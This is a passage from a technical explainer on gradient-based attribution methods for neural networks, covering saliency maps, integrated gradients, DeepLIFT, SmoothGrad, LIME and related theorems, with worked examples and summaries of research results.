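The last two steps discard information. If the derivatives for a pixel's red, green and blue values are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, the map shows only 0.5. Brightening all three colours equally would lower the logit at a rate of 0.2, but a reader can't work this out from the map because it omits the signs and the other two derivatives. The gradient gives the effect of a small change in any direction, whereas the map only ranks pixels by the logit's strongest response to a change in a single colour.

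Simonyan and colleagues used the 2013 ImageNet challenge to test whether the maps could locate objects. They took the most sensitive 5% of pixels as samples of the object and the least sensitive 30% as samples of the background. A segmentation algorithm then used the colours of these samples to outline the object, and they drew a box around the largest connected piece. They did this for each of the network's five most likely classes. The error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner and 50.0% for their entry from the year before, which, unlike the new network, had learned from labelled object positions.

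This shows that the most sensitive pixels often lie on the object, but it is weaker evidence that the maps explain the classification. The boxes depended partly on the colour segmentation. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, an accurate map would highlight the water and produce a bad box.

### Gradient times input

A saliency map shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel and takes no account of how bright the pixel is. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the input. The products add up to

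∇f(x) · x = the rate of change of f((1 + t)x) at t = 0

which is the directional derivative along the input itself. It measures how fast the output changes as the whole input is scaled up. Each product is also a linear prediction of how much the output would fall if that one input were set to zero.

For language models, the input is each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the model. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which takes the gradient of a target, such as the log-probability of the next token, and multiplies it entry by entry with each input token's embedding. The sum of the products for a token is its score.

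In a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants added in each layer), the products of each input coordinate and its partial derivative add up to the output exactly. Multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies the input to every first-layer unit by α. No unit switches on or off, so each unit's output is also multiplied by α, and the same happens in every later layer. Therefore f(αx) = αf(x), and differentiating both sides with respect to α at α = 1 gives ∇f(x) · x = f(x).

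In any ReLU network, the output equals the total of gradient times input plus the sum of all the biases, each multiplied by the output's derivative with respect to it. The two-input network from the first section has one bias, the −1 in its first hidden unit. Without it, the logit at (1, 0.5) would be 3 × 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.5, which is also the total of gradient times input there. The logit's derivative with respect to the bias is 3, so the bias contributes −1 × 3 = −3 and the logit is 0.5.

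Several other methods give the same scores as gradient times input in bias-free ReLU networks with a baseline of zero. They include DeepLIFT and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which both pass scores back through the network layer by layer, and integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from the baseline. Transformers do not have the scaling property, because attention and normalisation do not respond in proportion to their inputs.

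Even when the total is exact, how it is divided among the inputs depends on what zero represents. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks that classified handwritten digits identically, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. The gradients were the same, but gradient times input differed. Gradient times input gives no attribution to pixels with the value zero, which are the black background in the first encoding and the white strokes of the digit in the second.

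### Combining derivatives over a dataset

To find out which inputs matter to a model in general, researchers compute the derivative for every example in a dataset and summarise the results. The simplest summary is the mean, but positive and negative derivatives cancel. The root mean square avoids this by squaring the derivatives, averaging them and taking the square root. The maximum absolute value shows the strongest effect on any example. The table compares these measures for three imaginary inputs and 100 examples:

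| Derivatives over 100 examples | Mean | Standard deviation | Root mean square | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on every example | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 on half, −3 on half | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 on one example, 0 on the rest | 0.1 | 0.995 | 1 | 10 |

The mean assigns the second input zero importance, although that input has the largest effect on 99 of the 100 examples. The root mean square assigns the same importance to the first input and the third, which has a large effect on one example and none on the others.

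Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, combine such measures into a single curve. They raise the absolute derivatives to a power α, average them, take the α-th root and plot the result against α. The result is the mean absolute derivative when α is 1 and the root mean square when α is 2, and it approaches the maximum as α grows. A steep curve is a sign that an input matters mainly in a few places. The curve is flat for the first input in the table and rises from 0.1 to 10 for the third.

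They also read a nonzero mean with a standard deviation near zero as a sign that the output depends linearly on the input. A large standard deviation suggests a nonlinear relationship, but it may come from an interaction with another input. The product x1x2, for example, is linear in x1 for any fixed x2, but its derivative with respect to x1 is x2, which varies across examples.

Horel and colleagues tested the root mean square on data from a known formula:

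Y = cos(X1) + sin(X2) + 2X3 + X4 + 0.01X5 + noise

All five inputs followed a standard normal distribution. In a network trained on this data, X3 was twice as important as X4, X1 and X2 were about equally important, and X5 hardly mattered. This agrees with the formula, whose root-mean-square derivatives are about 0.66 for X1, 0.75 for X2, 2 for X3, 1 for X4 and 0.01 for X5. Using the mean derivative instead would have given X1 an importance of zero, because the positive and negative values of its derivative, −sin(X1), cancel out.

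They then trained a network to predict credit card defaults from 23 features. About ten features accounted for 90% of the total importance, and a smaller network trained on only those had a test error of 18.5%, compared with 18.7% for the original. Computing the importances for 25,000 customers took half a second. LIME, a method that fits a separate linear model around each prediction, took six hours and produced a similar ranking.

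### Do the maps depend on the trained weights?

A heatmap that outlines a bird can look like a good explanation for the label "bird" without being one, since an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces a similar picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore proposed replacing a network's trained weights with random ones and comparing the maps before and after. A map that stays the same can't explain anything the network has learned.

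"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothing. It randomised the layers one block at a time, starting at the output, until no trained weights were left. It measured how similar the resulting saliency maps were to the originals in several ways, including the rank correlation between pixel scores with and without their signs.

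| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changed |
| Grad-CAM | Map changed |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Map looked similar, but its signs no longer matched |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Map hardly changed |

Grad-CAM makes a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer by weighting that layer's activations by their gradients. Guided backpropagation follows the ordinary backward pass but also sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, so the result is no longer a derivative of the output. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the two maps.

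Gradient times input kept its appearance because the image is a factor in the product. Where a digit's background is zero, the product is also zero, whatever the gradient is. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random numbers, the structure of the image still dominated the product.

In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. The gradient maps again changed substantially, but the maps of gradient times input changed mainly in their signs, and the digits remained visible in them.

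Sundararajan and Taly (2018) questioned an early version of the first test. They found that integrated gradients failed it when the comparison used absolute values but passed when the comparison kept the signs, which are part of the explanation.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the result also depends on the task. In a picture of a single digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a trained and a random network may give similar maps even if the method works. In one of the tasks they designed to avoid this problem, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the check because it highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained ones. However, Yona and Greenfeld judged this by looking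 at example maps, which Adebayo and colleagues had shown can be misleading.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that the test shouldn't be used to rank methods. Lower similarity counts as better, so a method that outputs random noise scores very well. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage unrelated to accuracy.

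Randomising the upper layers also preserves some of a network's behaviour, so an accurate explanation should stay partly the same. Features that the lower layers ignore stay irrelevant, and strong activations tend to stay influential. If two groups have equally many activations, but those in one group are ten times as large, random weights that give the stronger group a positive total effect on a unit give the weaker group a greater effect only about 3% of the time. In ResNet-34, which has residual connections, the logits before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated.

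Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation test with one that blurs the highest-scoring regions of an image and measures how far the prediction falls. Guided backpropagation did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on the blurring test, but worse on the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should depend on the weights, but recommend using the randomisation test only to detect whether randomisation has any effect.

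Researchers still test gradient maps by randomizing a model's weights. *GeoXplain* (2026) ran this test on Aurora, a weather forecasting model, and found that the gradient map almost vanished when all the weights were random. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient. It is unsurprising that the gradient passes, since the gradient of a linear model is its weights. A map can depend on every weight and still poorly predict what would happen if part of the image were removed.

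### Adding the same function to every logit

The second criticism concerns the choice of output. A classifier turns its logits z into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that this number can be any function g(x) of the input. Adding g(x) to every logit leaves the network's predictions and training loss unchanged, but changes the gradient of each logit by ∇g.

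Suppose a classifier has two inputs and two classes, with logits z1 = x1 and z2 = −x1. Only x1 affects the probabilities. Now add 10x2 to both logits:

| Quantity differentiated | Gradient before | Gradient after |
|---|---|---|
| z1 | (1, 0) | (1, 10) |
| z1 − z2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| p1, where x1 = 0 | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| p1, where x1 = 3 | (0.005, 0) | (0.005, 0) |

After the change, a saliency map for the first logit would show x2 as by far the more important input, even though it has no effect on the prediction. Differentiating the logit difference or the probability instead solves this problem, because g cancels.

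With two classes, the gradient of p1 is p1(1 − p1) times the gradient of the logit difference. The two gradients point in the same direction, but the first shrinks as the model becomes more confident. At x1 = 3, where p1 is 99.8%, it is about a hundredth of its size at x1 = 0. The logit difference does not have this weakness. With more than two classes, however, it compares the chosen class with only one rival, and a different rival may give a different map. The gradient of a probability takes all the classes into account:

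∇p_i = p_i (∇z_i − Σ_j p_j ∇z_j)

A class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, so Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so one logit alone does not determine the prediction, although its gradient correctly describes how that logit changes with the input.

Training doesn't rule out a large shared function g, because the loss is the same with or without it. Someone can also add one deliberately. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) altered an image classifier so that heatmaps based on its logits highlighted the upper left corner regardless of the class, while those based on probabilities stayed the same.

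This makes it puzzling that logit gradients in ordinary networks look meaningful. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that these gradients reflect an implicit model of what each class looks like. If we treat exp(z_i) as proportional to the probability density of images in class i, the gradient of the logit z_i points towards images more typical of that class.

To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer image classifier whose implicit densities matched the data better or worse. They then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's average colour and measured the accuracy that remained. Networks whose densities matched the data better had gradients that were better at identifying unimportant pixels. Their gradients even did this for the standard network better than its own gradients did. For very small changes to the input, a network's own gradient predicts its response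 at least as well as any other network's gradient. But the test makes large changes, and a gradient that reflects what typical images look like may help more there.

Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers, but they don't consider the gradient of the loss fully reliable either. A tiny, rapid ripple in the loss, like the function 0.01 sin(1000x) in the first section, can change its gradient greatly. This differs from the problem with logit gradients because the ripple does change the predictions slightly, and the gradient describes its slope correctly. In practice, though, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the results of gradient methods varied considerably between logits and probabilities, and that logits were better for locating the relevant part of an image.

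### Tests on language models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested whether attribution scores identify the words that a language model relies on. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, deleted the rest and measured how much of the original prediction remained. They repeated this with 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the chosen tokens beat, so a method no better than random selection should score about 50%.

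Researchers tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, using gradient scores and attention scores, which measure how strongly the model's attention layers weight each token. The win rate was below 50% in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and score type, mostly for gradient scores. Some were just below, such as 49.6%, but GPT-2's gradient scores had a win rate of 29.5% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. On the same task, the gradient scores of Llama 3.1 8B had the highest win rate in the study, 97.2%.

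Where gradients did badly, they often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. In one film review, they picked out "a" and "movie", while attention picked out "gorgeous" and "seductive". However, the win rates had no detectable correlation with how well the chosen words matched the words people had marked as important.

The results also depend on how the test removes words. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced the other tokens with words from unrelated examples instead of deleting them, the win rate of Llama 3.2's attention scores on the sentence task fell from 86.4% to 42.6%. The win rate of its gradients stayed at about 83%.

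*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a different flaw in tests that use each token's score as its probability of being kept. If one method's scores average 0.8 and another's 0.2, the first keeps four times as many tokens on average, which can improve its result even if both methods rank the tokens in the same order. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen to make the averages equal. They compared plain gradients, gradient times input and other methods on Llama and Mistral models, and no method was consistently best at finding tokens sufficient for the prediction.

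*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that an attribution can be faithful only with respect to a stated set of changes and a stated margin of error. By this definition, gradients are not faithful for changes such as deleting or masking a word, because these move the model's internal state a long way, while gradients measure the response to much smaller changes. On a plateau like those described in the previous section, the derivative can be close to zero even for a word whose removal would change the answer.

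## What can be done when the response is not linear over the change that matters?

When a network's output bends or flattens between two inputs, the derivative at one of them can miss most of the difference in output. Integrated gradients therefore averages derivatives along a path from a baseline to the input, SmoothGrad averages them over random points near the input, and DeepLIFT replaces them with finite differences inside the network. Averaging reduces noise, but the average can differ from the derivative at the input, so an attribution can divide the output's total change correctly and still not help predict the effect of a small change to the input.

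### Saturation

An output is saturated when it no longer responds to an input that has already had its effect. The function with a single ReLU from the first section is an example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output levels off at x = 1, so at x = 2 the derivative and gradient times input are both 0, although moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1.

Setting x back to 0 and running the network again would show the effect, but this can fail when there are several inputs. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network equivalent to 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). At (1, 1) the output is 1. Setting either input to zero leaves the output at 1, because the other input is enough to keep it there, while setting both to zero lowers it to 0. A test that removes one input at a time would therefore give both inputs an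 importance of zero.

### Adding up derivatives along a path

Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced, follows the output all the way from a baseline x′ to the input x. The points on the straight line between them are x′ + α(x − x′), with α going from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the output changes along this line at the rate

d/dα f(x′ + α(x − x′)) = ∇f(x′ + α(x − x′)) · (x − x′)

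which is the directional derivative along x − x′ at each point. Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives the total change in the output. The dot product on the right is a sum over the inputs, so its integral splits into one term per input:

f(x) − f(x′) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Each term is one input's attribution, calculated by multiplying the distance the input has moved by its average partial derivative along the path. The attributions therefore add up to the output difference, a property called completeness.

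For the saturating function with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path to x = 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 1/2, so the attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

The method also corrects the total for the two-input network from the first section. At (1, 0.5), gradient times input gave attributions of 1 and 2.5, although the output had risen by only 0.5. Along the straight path from (0, 0) to that point, the first hidden unit is off for the first two thirds, where the gradient is (−2, 2), and on for the last third, where it is (1, 5). The average gradient is therefore (−1, 3), and the attributions are −1 and 1.5, which add up to 0.5. The attribution of x1 is negative even though a slight increase in x1 at (1, 0.5) would raise the output.

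*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* assumed for its proof of completeness that the function was continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, but Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is not enough. Cantor's staircase, for example, is a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the integral of the derivative is 0. They prove completeness for Lipschitz continuous functions, whose steepness has a fixed limit, provided that the function is differentiable at almost every point of the path.

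Common networks meet the first condition, at least over a bounded range of inputs. The second can fail if the path runs along a kink, as the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) does for max(x1, x2). Software still returns a gradient there, but the attributions depend on how the code computes the maximum. If the slope of ReLU at zero is set to 0, x2 gets all the credit when the code uses x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), and x1 gets all of it when the code uses x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1).

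In practice, a program averages the gradients at evenly spaced points on the path. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the output difference, although a highly nonlinear translation model took 100 to 1,000. With 20 points, taken at the end of each step, the total for the saturating function is 0.9 instead of 1. Comparing the total with the output difference is a useful check, but it can miss errors in individual attributions that cancel out.

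### Choosing the baseline and the path

Every attribution is relative to the baseline. For the saturating function at x = 2, a baseline of 1 gives an attribution of 0, because the output is 1 at both x = 1 and x = 2. An input that equals its baseline value always gets an attribution of zero, just as an input of zero does with gradient times input.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline that has an output near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image or, for text, embeddings of zero. The second condition matters because a photograph of a microscope with a small adversarial change might also score zero for "elephant", but the attributions could then reflect that change. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing the baseline by asking what to measure differences against. For networks that classify DNA sequences, they used the average frequencies of the four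 DNA letters as the baseline, or averaged the results over baselines made by shuffling the sequence.

The attributions also depend on the path. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with the product x1x2, which rises from 0 to 1 between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The partial derivative with respect to x1 is x2, so the attribution of x1 is the area under the path, and the attribution of x2 is the area above it. The straight line gives 1/2 to each. If x1 changes first, x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 1, because x2 is still 0 while x1 changes. A path that goes once clockwise around the unit square and then follows the straight line gives 1.5 to x1 and −0.5 to x2. The total is 1 in all three cases.

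Path methods have several desirable properties, which is one argument for using them. For example, they give an attribution of zero to an input that never affects the output. They are also linear. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains this property with ensembles: if a model is a weighted sum of several networks, its attributions should be the same weighted sum of the networks' attributions.

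*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* justifies the straight-line path by symmetry. If swapping two inputs never changes the function, and the inputs have equal values at the baseline and at the end, they should get equal attributions. The paper states that the straight line is the only path that guarantees this, but Lerma and Lucas found a counterexample. The requirement doesn't cover inputs with unequal values, so a method can use curved paths for those and straight ones for the rest. They still see no reason to prefer such a method. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), however, adapts the path to the network to reduce noise, while keeping completeness and symmetry.

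Another option is to switch the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, and average each input's effect on the output over every possible order. This gives Shapley values, which the SHAP method estimates. For the function min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole rise of 1 to x1, while Shapley values attribute 1/2 to each input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* says that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

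Integrated gradients also works for internal activations, and researchers use it there to find the components behind an output.

### Finite differences inside the network

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, also divides the difference between the output and its value at a reference input, but needs only one backward pass. It first runs the network on both inputs and records how much each unit's value differs. In the backward pass, it replaces the slope of each nonlinear function with a ratio of finite differences:

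multiplier = change in the unit's output / change in the unit's input

It then combines these multipliers with the weights in the same way that backpropagation combines derivatives.

In the saturating function, as x goes from the reference of 0 to 2, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. The multiplier is the change in output divided by the change in input, or −1 / −2 = 1/2. The two minus signs around the ReLU cancel, so the contribution of x is 2 × 1/2 = 1, the same as with integrated gradients.

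DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in attribution. For a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10), gradient times input is zero until x reaches 10, then jumps to just over 10 although the output is still almost zero. With a reference input of 0, DeepLIFT's attribution equals the output, so it rises continuously from zero.

The disadvantage is that two networks that compute the same function can get different attributions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives this pair:

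- ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

Both networks' outputs rise from 0 at the reference, (0, 0), to 1 at (3, 1). DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network and 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both, because it depends only on the function. DeepLIFT's different attributions for the same function are an objection to it if the aim is to explain the function, but less clearly so if the aim is to explain how a particular network computes it.

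DeepLIFT's basic rule also gives all the credit for min(x1, x2) to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added the RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately and gives results closer to Shapley values.

### Averaging over nearby inputs

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) addressed a different problem, the speckled appearance of gradient maps. They moved an image a short distance in a random direction, too little for a person to notice, and the partial derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably along the way. They suggested that these fluctuations, which have little meaning, cause the speckles. SmoothGrad makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise to each and averages their gradients.

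For ordinary networks, the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average:

E[∇f(x + ε)] = ∇ E[f(x + ε)]

SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of a version of f blurred by the noise it adds to the input. For example, the function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) is a straight line with a tiny ripple. Its derivative at zero is 11, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 averages out the ripple, so the derivative of the blurred function is 1.

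| Step from zero | Actual change | Predicted from the gradient | Predicted from SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The gradient correctly describes the network's response to a small change in the input, and SmoothGrad its response to a larger one, so what looks like noise in a gradient map can be an accurate description of the network at a small scale. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that these speckles might reflect how the network classifies images.

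SmoothGrad does not reliably solve saturation. When noise is added to x = 2 in the saturating function, the slope is nonzero only if the noise takes x below 1. With a standard deviation of 0.1 this almost never happens, so the result is practically 0. With a standard deviation of 1 it happens 16% of the time, so the result is 0.16.

For ImageNet pictures, Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement from averaging more than 50 noisy copies. They judged the maps by eye, which shows that the maps look clearer but not that they predict the network's behaviour better. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the remaining speckle to noise that pushes pixels outside their valid range. Half of the noisy copies make a fully white pixel brighter than white, so the average includes gradients at impossible images.

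### Interactions between inputs

Dividing a change in output among individual inputs hides how the inputs interact. For example, between (0, 0) and (1, 1), integrated gradients attributes 1/2 to each input for both x1x2 and (x1 + x2)/2. But raising only x1 from 0 to 1 leaves the first function at 0 and raises the second to 1/2. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* says that it does not address interactions between inputs.

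The second-order Taylor approximation includes them:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · δ + ½ Σ_ij H_ij δ_i δ_j

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The entry H_ij is how fast the derivative with respect to input i changes as input j changes. The diagonal entries describe the curvature of each input's own effect, and the others describe interactions. For x1x2 at (0, 0), the gradient is zero and both interaction entries are 1, so the approximation for a step of (1, 1) is ½ (1 + 1) = 1, which is exact.

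An image with 150,528 input values has over 11 billion pairs of values, too many to compute or display a second derivative for each. Differentiating a directional derivative once more takes only a few passes through the network. This gives the product of the Hessian and the chosen direction, which shows how moving in that direction would change every partial derivative.

Second derivatives still describe the function only near the starting point. In a ReLU network, the Hessian is zero everywhere except at the kinks, where it does not exist, so it misses saturation. Second derivatives also help little when a smooth curve starts on a plateau. The S-shaped curve in the second section rises by almost 1 between two prompts, but adding the second-order term at the start increases the predicted rise only from 0.0009 to about 0.01.

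A finite difference can measure an interaction across a kink:

f(both inputs changed) − f(only x1 changed) − f(only x2 changed) + f(neither changed)

For 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), starting from (1, 1) and setting inputs to zero, the interaction between the inputs is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. Removing either input alone has no effect, but removing both lowers the output by 1. Researchers similarly use finite steps to test how a concept direction affects a model.

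The table compares the methods on the saturating function at x = 2, where the baseline is 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1:

| Method | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | How fast does the output change for a very small step? |
| SmoothGrad | 0.16 | What is the average rate of change at inputs near 2? |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | How much of the change since the baseline is due to x, if all inputs move together? |
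| DeepLIFT | 1 | How much of that change is due to x, if each unit passes on its change in proportion? |
| Second derivative | 0 | How fast does the rate of change itself vary at 2? |

### Fitting a linear model around the input

LIME explains a prediction without using derivatives. It samples inputs near the original input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to these input-output pairs. The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation.

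Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that a continuous form of LIME, C-LIME, gives the same result as SmoothGrad if both use the same Gaussian noise and enough samples. C-LIME fits an ordinary least-squares model to the outputs at the noisy inputs. With one input a and noise of variance σ², the slope of the fitted line is

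cov(a, f(a)) / σ²

By Stein's lemma, a result in statistics, this covariance equals σ² times the average derivative of f when a is Gaussian. The σ² cancels, so the slope is SmoothGrad. We can therefore estimate the gradient of the blurred function from outputs alone, which is useful when we can't access a model's internals. This takes more samples than SmoothGrad does. In the theoretical bounds of Agarwal and colleagues, the number of samples grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs for SmoothGrad, but slightly faster than the number of inputs for C-LIME. SmoothGrad also converged faster in their experiments.

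Ordinary LIME has a less direct relationship with the gradient. For tabular data, it divides the range of each feature into boxes, by default four, and the surrogate uses only whether a sample falls in the same box as the original input. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out the coefficients for the case where the model itself is linear. Each one is proportional to the model's partial derivative, and their formula amounts to

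coefficient = partial derivative × (average feature value inside the box − average outside it)

where the averages give more weight to samples near the input. The coefficient therefore resembles an attribution more than a sensitivity, because it multiplies a derivative by a distance.

That distance depends on where the boxes lie and on the bandwidth, a setting that controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. For the model 10x1 − 10x2, Garreau and von Luxburg obtained coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model is equally sensitive to both features. When they changed the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53, the second coefficient became zero because the two averages for x2 were equal, so a user could wrongly conclude that x2 has no effect. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg found that LIME can also give misleading explanations of models such as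 decision trees, which divide the inputs into regions with constant outputs.

For images, LIME removes whole patches of neighbouring pixels instead of using boxes. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) showed that, for smooth models, LIME's coefficient for a patch is close to the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, brought eight methods into one framework. Each finds the linear model that best fits the network over some set of inputs, called the neighbourhood, and the fit can compare either outputs or gradients:

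| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gaussian noise that shrinks to zero | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| Integrated gradients | The input multiplied by numbers from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient times input | The input multiplied by numbers just below 1 | Gradients |
| LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | The input with some features set to zero | Outputs |

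KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, and occlusion removes one feature at a time. DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation do not fit the framework.

Han and colleagues then proved a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the largest error of the best possible linear model over all inputs. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least d in another. This is because no linear model has a largest error below d, so every such explanation has an error of at least d at some input, and therefore in any neighbourhood that contains that input. For example, over the range from 0 to 2, the best line for the saturating function is 0.5x + 0.25, which is wrong by 0.25 at 0, 1 and 2. Any line must be wrong by at least that much somewhere in the range.

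The theorem's bad neighbourhood may contain only unrealistic inputs, but the choice of neighbourhood also matters in practice. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country, then changed the features that each method ranked as least important. When they set these features to zero, integrated gradients, gradient times input, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A test of explanations therefore favours methods whose neighbourhood resembles the changes made in the test.

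They also recommend choosing methods that recover the weights of a model that is already linear. The gradient and SmoothGrad do this, while integrated gradients and LIME, in the form they analyse, return each weight multiplied by its input. This is a good reason to avoid those two methods when measuring sensitivities, but the product is the correct answer for attribution, as in the example of the flat's rent.

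### Why complete attributions can fail locally

The result of Han and colleagues says that an explanation must fail somewhere. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which appeared in the journal PNAS in 2024, proved that certain attributions can fail right at the input they are supposed to explain. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

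- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the output minus its average over the baseline, which may be one input or many.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem applies when a user sees only a feature's attribution and must decide between two descriptions of the model near the input, such as whether the output rises or falls with the feature. It assumes, first, that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood being described and, second, that the possible models include functions with either behaviour inside the neighbourhood and any piecewise linear continuation outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second assumption.

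The proof relies on the function being unconstrained outside the neighbourhood of x. For a model with one feature and a single baseline x′, completeness fixes the attribution at f(x) − f(x′), however the output behaves in between. The function can therefore behave in any way near x and still have any desired attribution, as long as it takes the right value at x′. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features, because adding features that have no effect leaves the attribution unchanged.

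Two functions illustrate this for the input 1 and the baseline 0:

- A(x) = x
- B(x) = 3x − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5)

A and B both rise from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so every complete method attributes 1 to x for both. But near the input, A rises at a rate of 1 and B falls at a rate of 1. Any rule for reading the attribution must treat A and B the same way. If it answers "rising" with probability p, it is right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p, just like a guess that ignores the model. Functions that are identical near the input can also get different attributions. For example, 0.5 + ReLU(x − 0.5) is identical to A above 0.5, but its attribution is 0.5.

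The theorem does not apply to the gradient, because the gradient is not complete. At 1, the gradient is +1 for A and −1 for B, so it tells them apart. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can distinguish a sensitive model from an insensitive one in a small enough neighbourhood. Their proof chooses the neighbourhood's size separately for each function, so a guarantee for a class of models also requires a limit on curvature. Without that limit, a function could be flat at the input and turn sharply just beyond it.

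The theorem also leaves the original purpose of attribution intact, since A and B are still 1 higher at the input than at the baseline. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. But that meaning is a share of the change from baseline to input, and users often read it as a prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival, a conclusion that the values alone do not support.

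### How often the failure occurs

The theorem is about the worst case, and trained networks might rarely behave like B, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case. For the functions axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a suitable baseline and the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution, any complete and linear attribution differs in sign from the derivative at least a quarter of the time.

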